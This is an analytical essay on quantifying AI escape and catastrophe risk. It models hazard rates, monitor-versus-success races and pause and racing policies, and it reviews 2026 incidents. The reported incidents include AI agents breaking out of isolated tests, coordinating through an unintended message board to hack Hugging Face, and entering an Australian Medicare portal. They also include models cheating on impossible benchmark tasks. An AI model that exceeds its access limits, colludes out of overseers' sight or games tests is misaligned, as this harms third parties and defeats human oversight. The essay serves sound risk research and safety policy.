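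The total chance that an attempt ends the run is h = s + g + e. To escape on attempt t, the agent must first make t − 1 attempts that end nothing, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and then escape, which has probability e. If the three hazards stay constant, adding up these chances over the first K attempts gives

chance of escape = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

As the number of attempts grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and the chance of escape levels off at e/h. This limit is below 1 because the agent may finish its work or give up before it escapes. In the earlier examples, only a catastrophe could end the series, so a constant risk eventually made one certain.

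Bouke uses two examples to show why the ratio e/h isn't enough by itself. If completion and escape each have a 1% chance per attempt, and safe stops never happen, the chance of escape within ten attempts is 9.1% (the paper gives 9.2%). If each has a 10% chance, it is 44.6%. With no limit on attempts, both agents would eventually escape half the time, but the second would do so much sooner. Capping attempts at ten therefore reduces the risk of escape a lot for the first agent and very little for the second.

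When a task is impossible (s = 0), the agent can only stop, escape or keep trying, so safe stopping becomes much more important. The table assumes a 1% chance of escape on each attempt.

| Chance of a safe stop per attempt | Escape within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 63% | certain |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 9% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

The agent in the bottom row has the same chance of escaping on each attempt as the one in the top row, and is safer only because it usually stops trying before it succeeds.

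Developers seem able to change how often agents give up. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with contradictory requirements, which an agent can pass only by cheating. When OpenAI's GPT-5 was given the option to flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one group of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat in the first place, and the published totals don't separate the two effects. In another benchmark, nine models faced 1,036 tasks that they had no means of completing, and wrongly carried on in 24% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

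The escape hazard itself has two parts:

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and b is the chance that the attempt gets through. Training mostly affects a, while security around the agent mostly affects b. Halving either one halves the hazard. In one experiment that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, a model tried in 23 runs out of 25 and succeeded in three. Anyone who counted only successes would think the second model much safer, at 12% against 41%, even though it tried more often. Its good record depended on the barriers around it, and it might do much worse somewhere with weaker ones.

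### Many agents at once

The chance of escape levels off only within a single run, and developers keep starting new runs. If each of N agents has a chance F of escaping and the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. If the escapes may be linked, we know only that this chance is at least F, its value when either all the agents escape or none does, and at most N × F or 100%, whichever is smaller.

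If 20 agents each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 20%, and about 18% if the failures are independent. For 1,000 agents, the range is 1% to 100%, which is too wide to be of much use without knowing how closely the failures are linked.

Communication between agents can also change F. Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents shared information through an unintended channel. When agents share information this way, a thousand short runs might act like one run with a thousand times as many attempts. Bouke treats this as a hypothesis to test, since shared findings could also help agents finish their tasks properly or realise that they should stop.

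### The race between a success and a catch

A monitor that shuts an agent down adds another way for a run to end, so it raises h and lowers the chance of escape. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al.) applies the same idea to all of a developer's deployments, because a caught attempt changes what the developer does next.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, gets caught with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed. Let P be the chance that a success comes before the first catch. The first attempt succeeds with probability q. With probability 1 − q − c it fails unnoticed, which leaves the race exactly where it started. So

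P = q + (1 − q − c)P, which gives P = q ÷ (q + c).

This is Bouke's e/h again, with catches in place of completions and safe stops. The probabilities in the table are the same as in the earlier example, q = 1% and c = 49%, and only what people do after a catch is different.

| Response to a catch | Chance that an attempt eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every developer withdraws its systems after the first catch anywhere | 2% |
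| One developer restarts after each catch, with a fix that halves q | 4% |
| Five developers each withdraw only after their own first catch | 10% |
| One developer withdraws, but acts on only one catch in ten | 17% |
| Five developers each do the same | 60% |

The second row is fairly reassuring because, if each fix works well enough, the total risk stays small however many times a developer restarts. If the fixes don't reduce the risk, each restart adds another 2%, as each release does in Häggström's example.

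The third row covers the case where other developers don't react. Each runs a separate race, so each adds its own 2%, and one company's lucky catch protects only that company's systems. At least one other developer did react to OpenAI's disclosures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts and told Australia's parliament that it had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. A review is a much weaker response than a withdrawal, though it can turn up incidents that a company had missed.

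### Twelve hundred agents on one channel

The largest incident occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate found one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board the agents used, more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models.

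In 2024, Clymer and co-authors suggested that developers estimate the chance that AI systems would exchange many forbidden messages unnoticed. They feared that a group might do what no single system could. OpenAI's investigators later found that the agents had together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

People stopped the attack, and the failure was recoverable. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the tests. The next day, they connected the alarm to the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and no OpenAI customer data or products were affected.

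But OpenAI had caught its agents three times before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May, a team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert led staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but they decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation into an outage, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. It then resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

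In the race model, these were catches that did not end the race. The people who led the response in July didn't know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May. A developer with excellent detection can still behave like the one in the fourth row of the table if the person who sees the warning can't tell what it means or lacks the authority to stop a valuable test.

In response, OpenAI now requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training and tests, and it has begun rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. These changes raise d, the chance that a monitor ends the run,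 and g, the chance that the agent itself ends it. Stricter isolation is meant to lower b. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI was already monitoring many other training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

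Those figures are encouraging, but they come from testing safeguards against an attack that OpenAI had already studied and used to improve its monitors. A monitor should do better on a known attack than on a new one. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the fixes, which were outside the scope of their investigation. They spent a total of six days working at OpenAI and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July.

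### Fifty-four days without an alarm

A less visible case is more worrying for anyone relying on quick repair. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, a month after detecting the access.

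OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. More than one Australian site was involved, and Bot Mutiny mentions a notice from OpenAI about a sixth. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had responded badly and apologised.

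The delay did little damage, as far as anyone knows, because the intrusion didn't keep growing. A problem that doubled every week would have grown to about 200 times its size in 54 days, but would only have tripled in the 11 days between the second message board and OpenAI's alarm. People can recover from a slow or self-limiting failure even if they find it late, but whether they recover from a fast-growing one may depend on how soon they find it. The Australian case did little harm, but that doesn't show that people could recover from a fast-growing failure found just as late.

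### The UN panel's warning

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, chose the Hugging Face incident as the subject of its first thematic brief. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That could be temporary, so it's a broader category than catastrophe.

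In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present that summer. In Bouke's terms, the goal mostly affects *a*, the environment mostly affects *b*, and ability can raise both.

The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The incident is a real case to consider in the old dispute about how far lessons from early attempts apply to later ones. The panel adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason to share reports.

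Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as an unexplained technical problem with the models. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) fear, in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, that talk of "rogue" agents will help OpenAI defend itself in the investigations that followed. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

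The critics have a strong case about July 2026. OpenAI chose to run capable models with reduced safeguards, left its monitors off, and continued after warnings. In 19 of the 22 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open connection to the outside. Better security would probably have prevented most of the incidents, whatever the agents were inclined to do.

But the environment can't be the only safeguard for long if agents keep getting better at finding its weaknesses. When a is high, safety depends on keeping b very low against every attempt, and b is likely to rise with each more capable model unless security improves as fast. A company can be fully responsible for an incident without knowing how to train a model that would have stopped.

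### What the audit could not estimate

Bouke could not calculate a hazard rate from the incidents. People write these accounts after an agent has got past its barriers, so the accounts describe the successful attempt and rarely mention how many attempts came before it or how many the barriers blocked. Without those numbers, nobody can tell a persistent agent behind strong barriers from a mostly obedient one behind weak barriers. The list also doesn't include total use, so it can't show whether escapes are becoming rarer per run.

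None of the 102 evaluations recorded everything needed for the model, even though researchers control evaluations and can record everything. Of the 102, 87 recorded actions outside the agent's limits or cheating, but only 26 counted a safe stop as a separate, valid outcome, and only 20 did both. In 79, the researchers didn't distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed. Across the evaluations, researchers counted attempts in 17 different units, from single tool calls to minutes.

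A clean result can be misleading. One study found no unauthorised action in 840 runs, which by the rule of three would put the risk below about 0.4% per run. But the tasks were possible, and the software blocked the prohibited tools. Bouke points out that with b at zero, the study could not have produced an escape however determined the agents were. In OpenAI's tests, where many tasks had never been solved and the barriers had gaps, the share of agents using the message board rose from about zero at the lowest levels of reasoning effort to about 7% at the highest.

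Some of Bouke's classifications are also uncertain. A second person who read the same incident reports agreed with them 86% of the time on whether several agents had coordinated and 77% on whether the agent had stopped, but only 55% on whether its task had been possible. Most of the disagreements about the task arose because the developer hadn't made clear whether it was possible.

Bouke proposes that evaluators publish one line of data for every attempt, including blocked ones and failed efforts to stop. He also proposes that incident reports state whether the task was possible, whether the agent had a way to stop, and when people detected the problem. Twenty of the evaluations already have full step-by-step records, so other researchers could relabel some of the existing data. Even with complete records, researchers could estimate the chance of an escape but not of a catastrophe, because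 people survived all 20 escapes on Bouke's list and could study them afterwards.

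## Risk month by month during rapid AI progress

Forecasters can't calculate a monthly chance of catastrophe from records of escaped agents, so they have to use their judgment. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives a worked example for a period of rapid progress. The period begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The chance would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

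### Where the judgments come from

The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and did not calculate the 75% from data. It says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how difficult alignment will be. Its separate forecasting model gives the period a median length of 9 to 18 months and a 90th-percentile length of 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

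Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also put the risk at 75% in a world with almost no dedicated safety effort, and at 7% under his most ambitious plan. He takes part in the same debates as Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Part of the gap arises because the 75% assumes that rapid progress happens at full speed, while these lower figures also count futures in which it doesn't.

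The 40% depends on how long American companies could slow down without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months ahead of China, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. An international agreement could allow a much longer slowdown. In *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't expect to happen, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

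A 40% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.51. Spread over three companies and 18 months, that is about 1% per company per month, which the group suggests as an example of a legal limit. If slowing down stretched the period to 30 months, the average would be nearer 0.6%. The group calls the 1% limit enormously high, but also thinks companies might find it extremely hard to meet. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour, and 1% a month is nearly 14,000 times that hourly rate.

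Assessors would have trouble measuring it, too. The research organisation METR already examines AI companies' risks from the inside, but its report doesn't give the probabilities that such a limit would require. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover becomes irreversible, which could be as early as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as late as when a billion people have died.

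### State hazard and step hazard

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model around this example. In it, a single leading lab divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The model represents a rival only as a deadline, under which the lab can reach each level of capability at most a year late.

The model includes two kinds of risk. State hazard accrues each month that a system of a given capability exists, because the system has more chances to act against its developers. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a more capable system, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Gan compares state hazard to the danger from cold and thin air on each day a mountaineer spends at high altitude, and step hazard to the risk of falling on each stretch of climbing, however many days it takes.

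Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of danger:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard, because e^(−0.69) is about one half. A lab that advances twice as fast has twice the step hazard each month, but for half as many months. Before allowing for S, its total step hazard therefore stays the same and its total state hazard halves. But the lab has less time to build up S before it reaches the most dangerous systems.

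A 75% risk means 1 − e^(−H) = 0.75, so the total hazard H is ln 4, or about 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state hazard and that three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range. Computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up research, so at full speed the lab covers that upper half in about the last three months.

The hazard therefore starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.2 a month, a rate that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed constant. The total risk over the first 15 months is 29%, and a lab that got through them safely would still face a risk of about 65% in the last three. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about where the danger lies, but if those assumptions are right, a safe first year would offer little reassurance.

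### What a year's pause does

If the lab stops advancing for a year at the beginning, step hazard immediately falls to zero. State hazard continues because the existing model is still running, but it starts at only 0.00235 a month and shrinks as researchers learn more. Over the year, it adds 0.018 to H.

When the lab starts advancing again, all its work is safer than it would have been without the pause. In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year of research leaves 36%. This reduces the cumulative hazard after the pause from 1.386 to 0.493. Adding the 0.018 from the pause itself gives 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

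The result matches the AI Futures Project's 40% because Gan chose the 8.3% to produce that match, interpreting the government limits in the example as a one-year pause. Gan had to choose a figure because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If the pause had left a 30% chance of catastrophe, the same method would have given about 11% a month, and a 50% chance would have given about 6%. Gan writes that the scenario's magnitudes are "judgments, not estimates".

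The condition for a pause to help is more general than these numbers. Let A be the hazard still ahead, w the monthly state hazard of the current model, and m the amount that a month of research adds to S. A pause of any length multiplies A by e^(−m × months), so it removes A × (1 − e^(−m × months)). While it lasts, it adds w × (1 − e^(−m × months)) ÷ m. The pause therefore reduces total risk if

m × A is larger than w,

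and otherwise increases it. Bostrom's rule for when to launch a superintelligence rests on a similar comparison between what people learn by waiting and what waiting costs them. The table applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause in which safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power, and after which the lab resumes its old pace.

| Pause begins | Monthly state hazard (w) | Hazard still ahead (A) | Total chance of catastrophe |
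|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0.002 | 1.39 | 40% |
| Month 12 | 0.018 | 1.23 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 0.051 | 1.05 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.183 | 0.66 | 90% |

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if it starts before a point just short of month 16. After that, a pause raises the risk, because the lab would already have a very dangerous system while it waited and little further danger to prepare for. If the lab moves its idle research computers to safety work, it learns about twice as fast. A pause at the start then leaves a 15% risk, and pausing helps until nearly month 17.

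Gan's lab keeps its most capable model running throughout the pause. A real lab could switch the model off or restrict what it can do, which would lower w. In the last row of the table, the lab would have to remove more than two thirds of the state hazard for the pause to help. Removing that much might be easy if the model runs only on the lab's own servers, but impossible once copies have escaped.

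If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero, and a lab that pauses and then resumes at its old pace only adds exposure. But computing power grows during the pause, so a lab that resumes with all its new computers passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it otherwise would. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start then cuts the risk by almost five percentage points, even without safety progress. This assumes that sudden progress is no more dangerous per step than gradual progress. Many people who worry about pauses fear the opposite, that a lab with a year's worth of unused computing power would make a reckless leap.

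### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project and Gan seem to disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project cares most about the late stages, when the danger is greatest and smarter AIs can help with alignment research. In Gan's main scenario, it is better to pause at the very beginning, because knowledge gained early reduces risk at every later stage.

Gan tested which assumptions would make a later pause better than an immediate one. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers learn on the first model no longer applies to the last, the best starting date moves to month 2, but this is barely better than pausing immediately. Waiting is clearly better only when both are true. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

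So even under assumptions that favour waiting, starting a pause too early adds three percentage points of risk, while in the main scenario starting too late can be disastrous. That's a good argument for erring on the early side. The argument is weaker if lessons from early systems hardly transfer to later ones, as Yudkowsky fears, since researchers would then spend an early pause studying the wrong systems. It is also weaker if the danger continues after the period ends, because knowledge gained late would still protect people afterwards.

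How a lab slows down matters as much as when it does. The next table compares five rules for slowing down, each of which delays progress by at most a year. In the last column, safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, but the risk at full speed is still 75%.

| Rule | Main scenario | Weak safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Less capability research and more safety research throughout | 16% | 60% |
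| One-year pause, with the idle computers doing safety research | 20% | 54% |
| One-year pause, with all computers serving customers | 63% | 69% |
| A cap on the monthly hazard, which the lab meets by slowing down | 65% | over 99% |
| Only older AI models may help with AI research | 68% | 87% |

The monthly cap does badly here because the lab slows down only when the hazard reaches the cap, late in the period, and then spends many months near it with systems that are already dangerous. A monthly hazard of 0.05 adds 0.6 to H over a year, so a cap that looks strict for one month can still allow a large total.

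This is a weakness of slowing down late, and a lab could satisfy a cap in better ways. Gan describes a lab that spends the first year only on safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety. The risk falls to 2% in the main scenario and stays below the cap until the end, but customers get no service for 30 months. The AI Futures Project also expects its risk limits to make companies choose safer designs and withdraw models they catch misbehaving, but Gan's lab can't do either.

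### Starting from 25%

The model can still be used by someone who thinks 75% is far too high. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan, repeats the calculation from lower starting points, assuming that a pause removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard as before, about 63%. It also considers a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without delaying anything. Under this policy, customers would lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received during the period.

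| Risk at full speed | After a year's pause at the start | After moving computing power from customers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 51% |
| 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

A lower starting risk shrinks each policy's effect in absolute terms but doesn't reverse it. If every hazard in the model is a fifth as large, the risk removed by a month's research and the risk added by a month's exposure both shrink to a fifth, so the date after which a pause does harm stays the same. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 75% could therefore agree on when a pause would reduce it, provided they also agreed on how fast safety research works and how the danger is spread over the period. They would still disagree about how much delay is worth accepting.

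The productivity of safety research matters more for that question. If each month added half as much to S as in the main scenario, a year's pause at the start would leave a 57% risk instead of 40%, even if the risk at full speed were still 75%. The companion paper's second policy reduces risk without any delay. People who debate only speed can overlook how much the risk depends on what a lab does with its computers.

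### Why faster progress can be safer

The simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner includes only state hazard, so faster progress lowers the cumulative hazard H by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. For example, ten years at a hazard of 1% a year add 0.1 to H, while five years add 0.05. Faster progress may also make the yearly hazard rise sooner, which could alarm people at the time.

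Faster growth can even make survival possible where it wasn't before. Suppose the hazard at technology level A is 1/A a year. If A is 1 + t after t years, the hazard falls too slowly for the total hazard H to be finite, so a catastrophe eventually happens. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, H is exactly 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

In this model, returning to an earlier, safer level of technology doesn't solve the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but people would again have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the standoffs that followed. Long-run survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero, and only better technology can bring it there.

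In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption drives the danger. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's work, he objected that technology itself probably drives the worst risks, so growing rich enough to consume more cautiously might not help. The 2024 version answers part of this objection by letting new technology raise the hazard directly. A planner can then reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process.

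However, the newer version also assumes that such sacrifices reduce the hazard very effectively. In an example that fits its conditions, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but using only half of what the technology offers cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubled and people kept their consumption steady, the hazard would therefore halve. This seems reasonable for polluting factories but is much less certain for AI, where a single developer who ignores the ban might cause a catastrophe.

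### Does safety keep up with the calendar or with technology?

The two models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Gan also finds that going slowly is dangerous if labs learn nothing from safety research. In that case, a lab that limits its capability research to 7.7% of its computers, instead of the usual 50%, raises the risk by about five percentage points because it spends longer at every level.

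In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, safety improves with technology, so faster progress makes people safer sooner. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a faster lab reaches dangerous systems with less of it. Suppose a lab will reach a dangerous level of capability in 30 months and spend ten months there, at a hazard of 0.02 a month. That adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard, H. If the lab doubles its speed and safety keeps pace with technology, it spends only five months there and adds 0.1. But if safety knowledge accumulates at Gan's monthly rate regardless of the lab's speed, the lab arrives with 15 months' less safety research behind it. The hazard is then 3.6 times as high, and the five months add 0.36.

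AI safety probably depends both on research that AI can speed up and on safeguards that take time however capable the AI is. If AI systems take over much of the safety research, progress in AI will speed up that research too, as the AI Futures Project expects. But governments still have to pass laws, and companies have to investigate failures and train people to respond to them. A general speed-up of AI would leave less time for this work before the most dangerous systems arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves warn that this kind of unbalanced acceleration can make survival impossible.

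Their warning about standing still applies mainly to long delays. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts H by 0.875, so other dangers would need a 58% chance of causing a catastrophe that year to cancel the benefit. If the risk at full speed is only 5%, a 3% chance would be enough, but even 3% is far above most estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. Over several decades, though, other dangers could add as much risk as the pause had removed.

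A permanent halt makes catastrophe certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, but in Gan's model the risk depends on whether safety research continues. If the lab stopped permanently at its starting point but continued that research, the remaining state hazard would add up to 0.027, or a 2.7% risk over all future time. This total assumes that researchers keep removing 8.3% of the remaining hazard every month and never run out of discoveries. If they stopped learning, the same halt would carry a 50% risk within 25 years.

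## Several companies sharing one catastrophe risk

In Gan's single-lab model, an early one-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by almost half. But several companies are developing advanced AI, and one that pauses alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. It commits the companies to controls and audits but does not cover how fast they may advance.

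### What the companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and should keep them from breaking into other people's systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

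The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Zuckerberg saying "this is a start". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they don't have to publish their audit results. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have since signed ten principles for responsible development.

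Two weeks before the six companies met, major developers had already backed an essay by Amodei that urged the industry to slow down, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Supporting a slowdown for everyone is much easier than slowing down first. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition makes such warnings harder to heed, though it may not have been the reason in this case.

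### Risk that falls on other people

Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Suppose that releasing a model would add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. The shareholders of a $2 trillion company would lose an average of $20 billion from that added risk, so they would profit from any release that brought in more. But the release would also cause 80 million expected deaths, which would cost $480 trillion at the $6 million per death that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents.

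Economists call a harm that falls on other people an externality. Executives would die in the catastrophe too, so they have a personal reason to be more careful than the shareholders' calculation suggests. But nothing makes them give full weight to everyone else's lives, and a company that does so voluntarily may fall behind competitors that don't.

### Three companies in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model to three companies. It reuses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps some value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

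Consider a company deciding whether to take one more month. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. In return, its systems become safer. But they produce only a third of the industry's hazard. If a month's delay by all three companies would cut the cumulative hazard, H, by V, a month's delay by one cuts it by V/3. A small cut in H raises the company's expected value by the same percentage, so the company waits only if

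V ÷ 3 > 0.25% + 2.5%,

which means that V must exceed 8.25%.

A rule that delays all three companies together cuts H by the full V. No company falls behind the others, so the only loss is the 0.25%. The companies would jointly gain from waiting another month whenever V is above 0.25%, but each refuses to wait on its own unless V is 33 times that threshold.

The table gives the results of racing, of the common rule, and of removing each cause of the race by itself.

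| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each takes full account of the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company instead first takes full account of the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that bears a third of the hazard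 acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large.

These shares also depend on the starting risk. If it is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average. The risk that companies impose on one another is then the larger cause. The common rule still lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%.

Gan did not measure how strongly real companies compete. The model sets the value of a head start at whatever level makes racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, so it can't be used to prove that competition explains their speed. Halving that value would lower the share to 8% and put the risk at 49%, while doubling it would raise the share to 95% and put the risk at 81%. No value of a head start produces the assumed race if the starting risk is below about 12% or the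 full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months.

The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it less than a thousandth of the computers. It maximises only the companies' joint value, which excludes what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. If the rule is allowed to delay AI by at most a year, even the best version leaves a 47% risk of catastrophe.

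### What audits and pledges can change

Suppose the accord's audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. In Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, a large improvement for a voluntary pact. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

Part of the difference arises because safer companies race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which would leave none for customers. The model allows this because its companies earn nothing from customers during the race. Real companies need revenue to pay for their computers, so the model may exaggerate how much of the safety gain they would lose by speeding up.

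A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. A pledge by all three to slow down wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each could gain by breaking it. An agreement among competitors to limit research may also conflict with antitrust law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although they deal with safety rather than speed.

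Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful about setting an example. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits favour companies with responsible practices and other companies copy those practices. He says competitors become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He runs one of the companies in the race, so he is not neutral, but the argument is plausible for practices that companies can copy with little sacrifice. A company that slows down, however, can lose its lead, and Amodei himself now wants speed limits in law.

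### Do more companies mean more risk?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger can rise when there are more teams, or when teams know more about one another's progress. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed. According to Gan's summary, dividing the industry into more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

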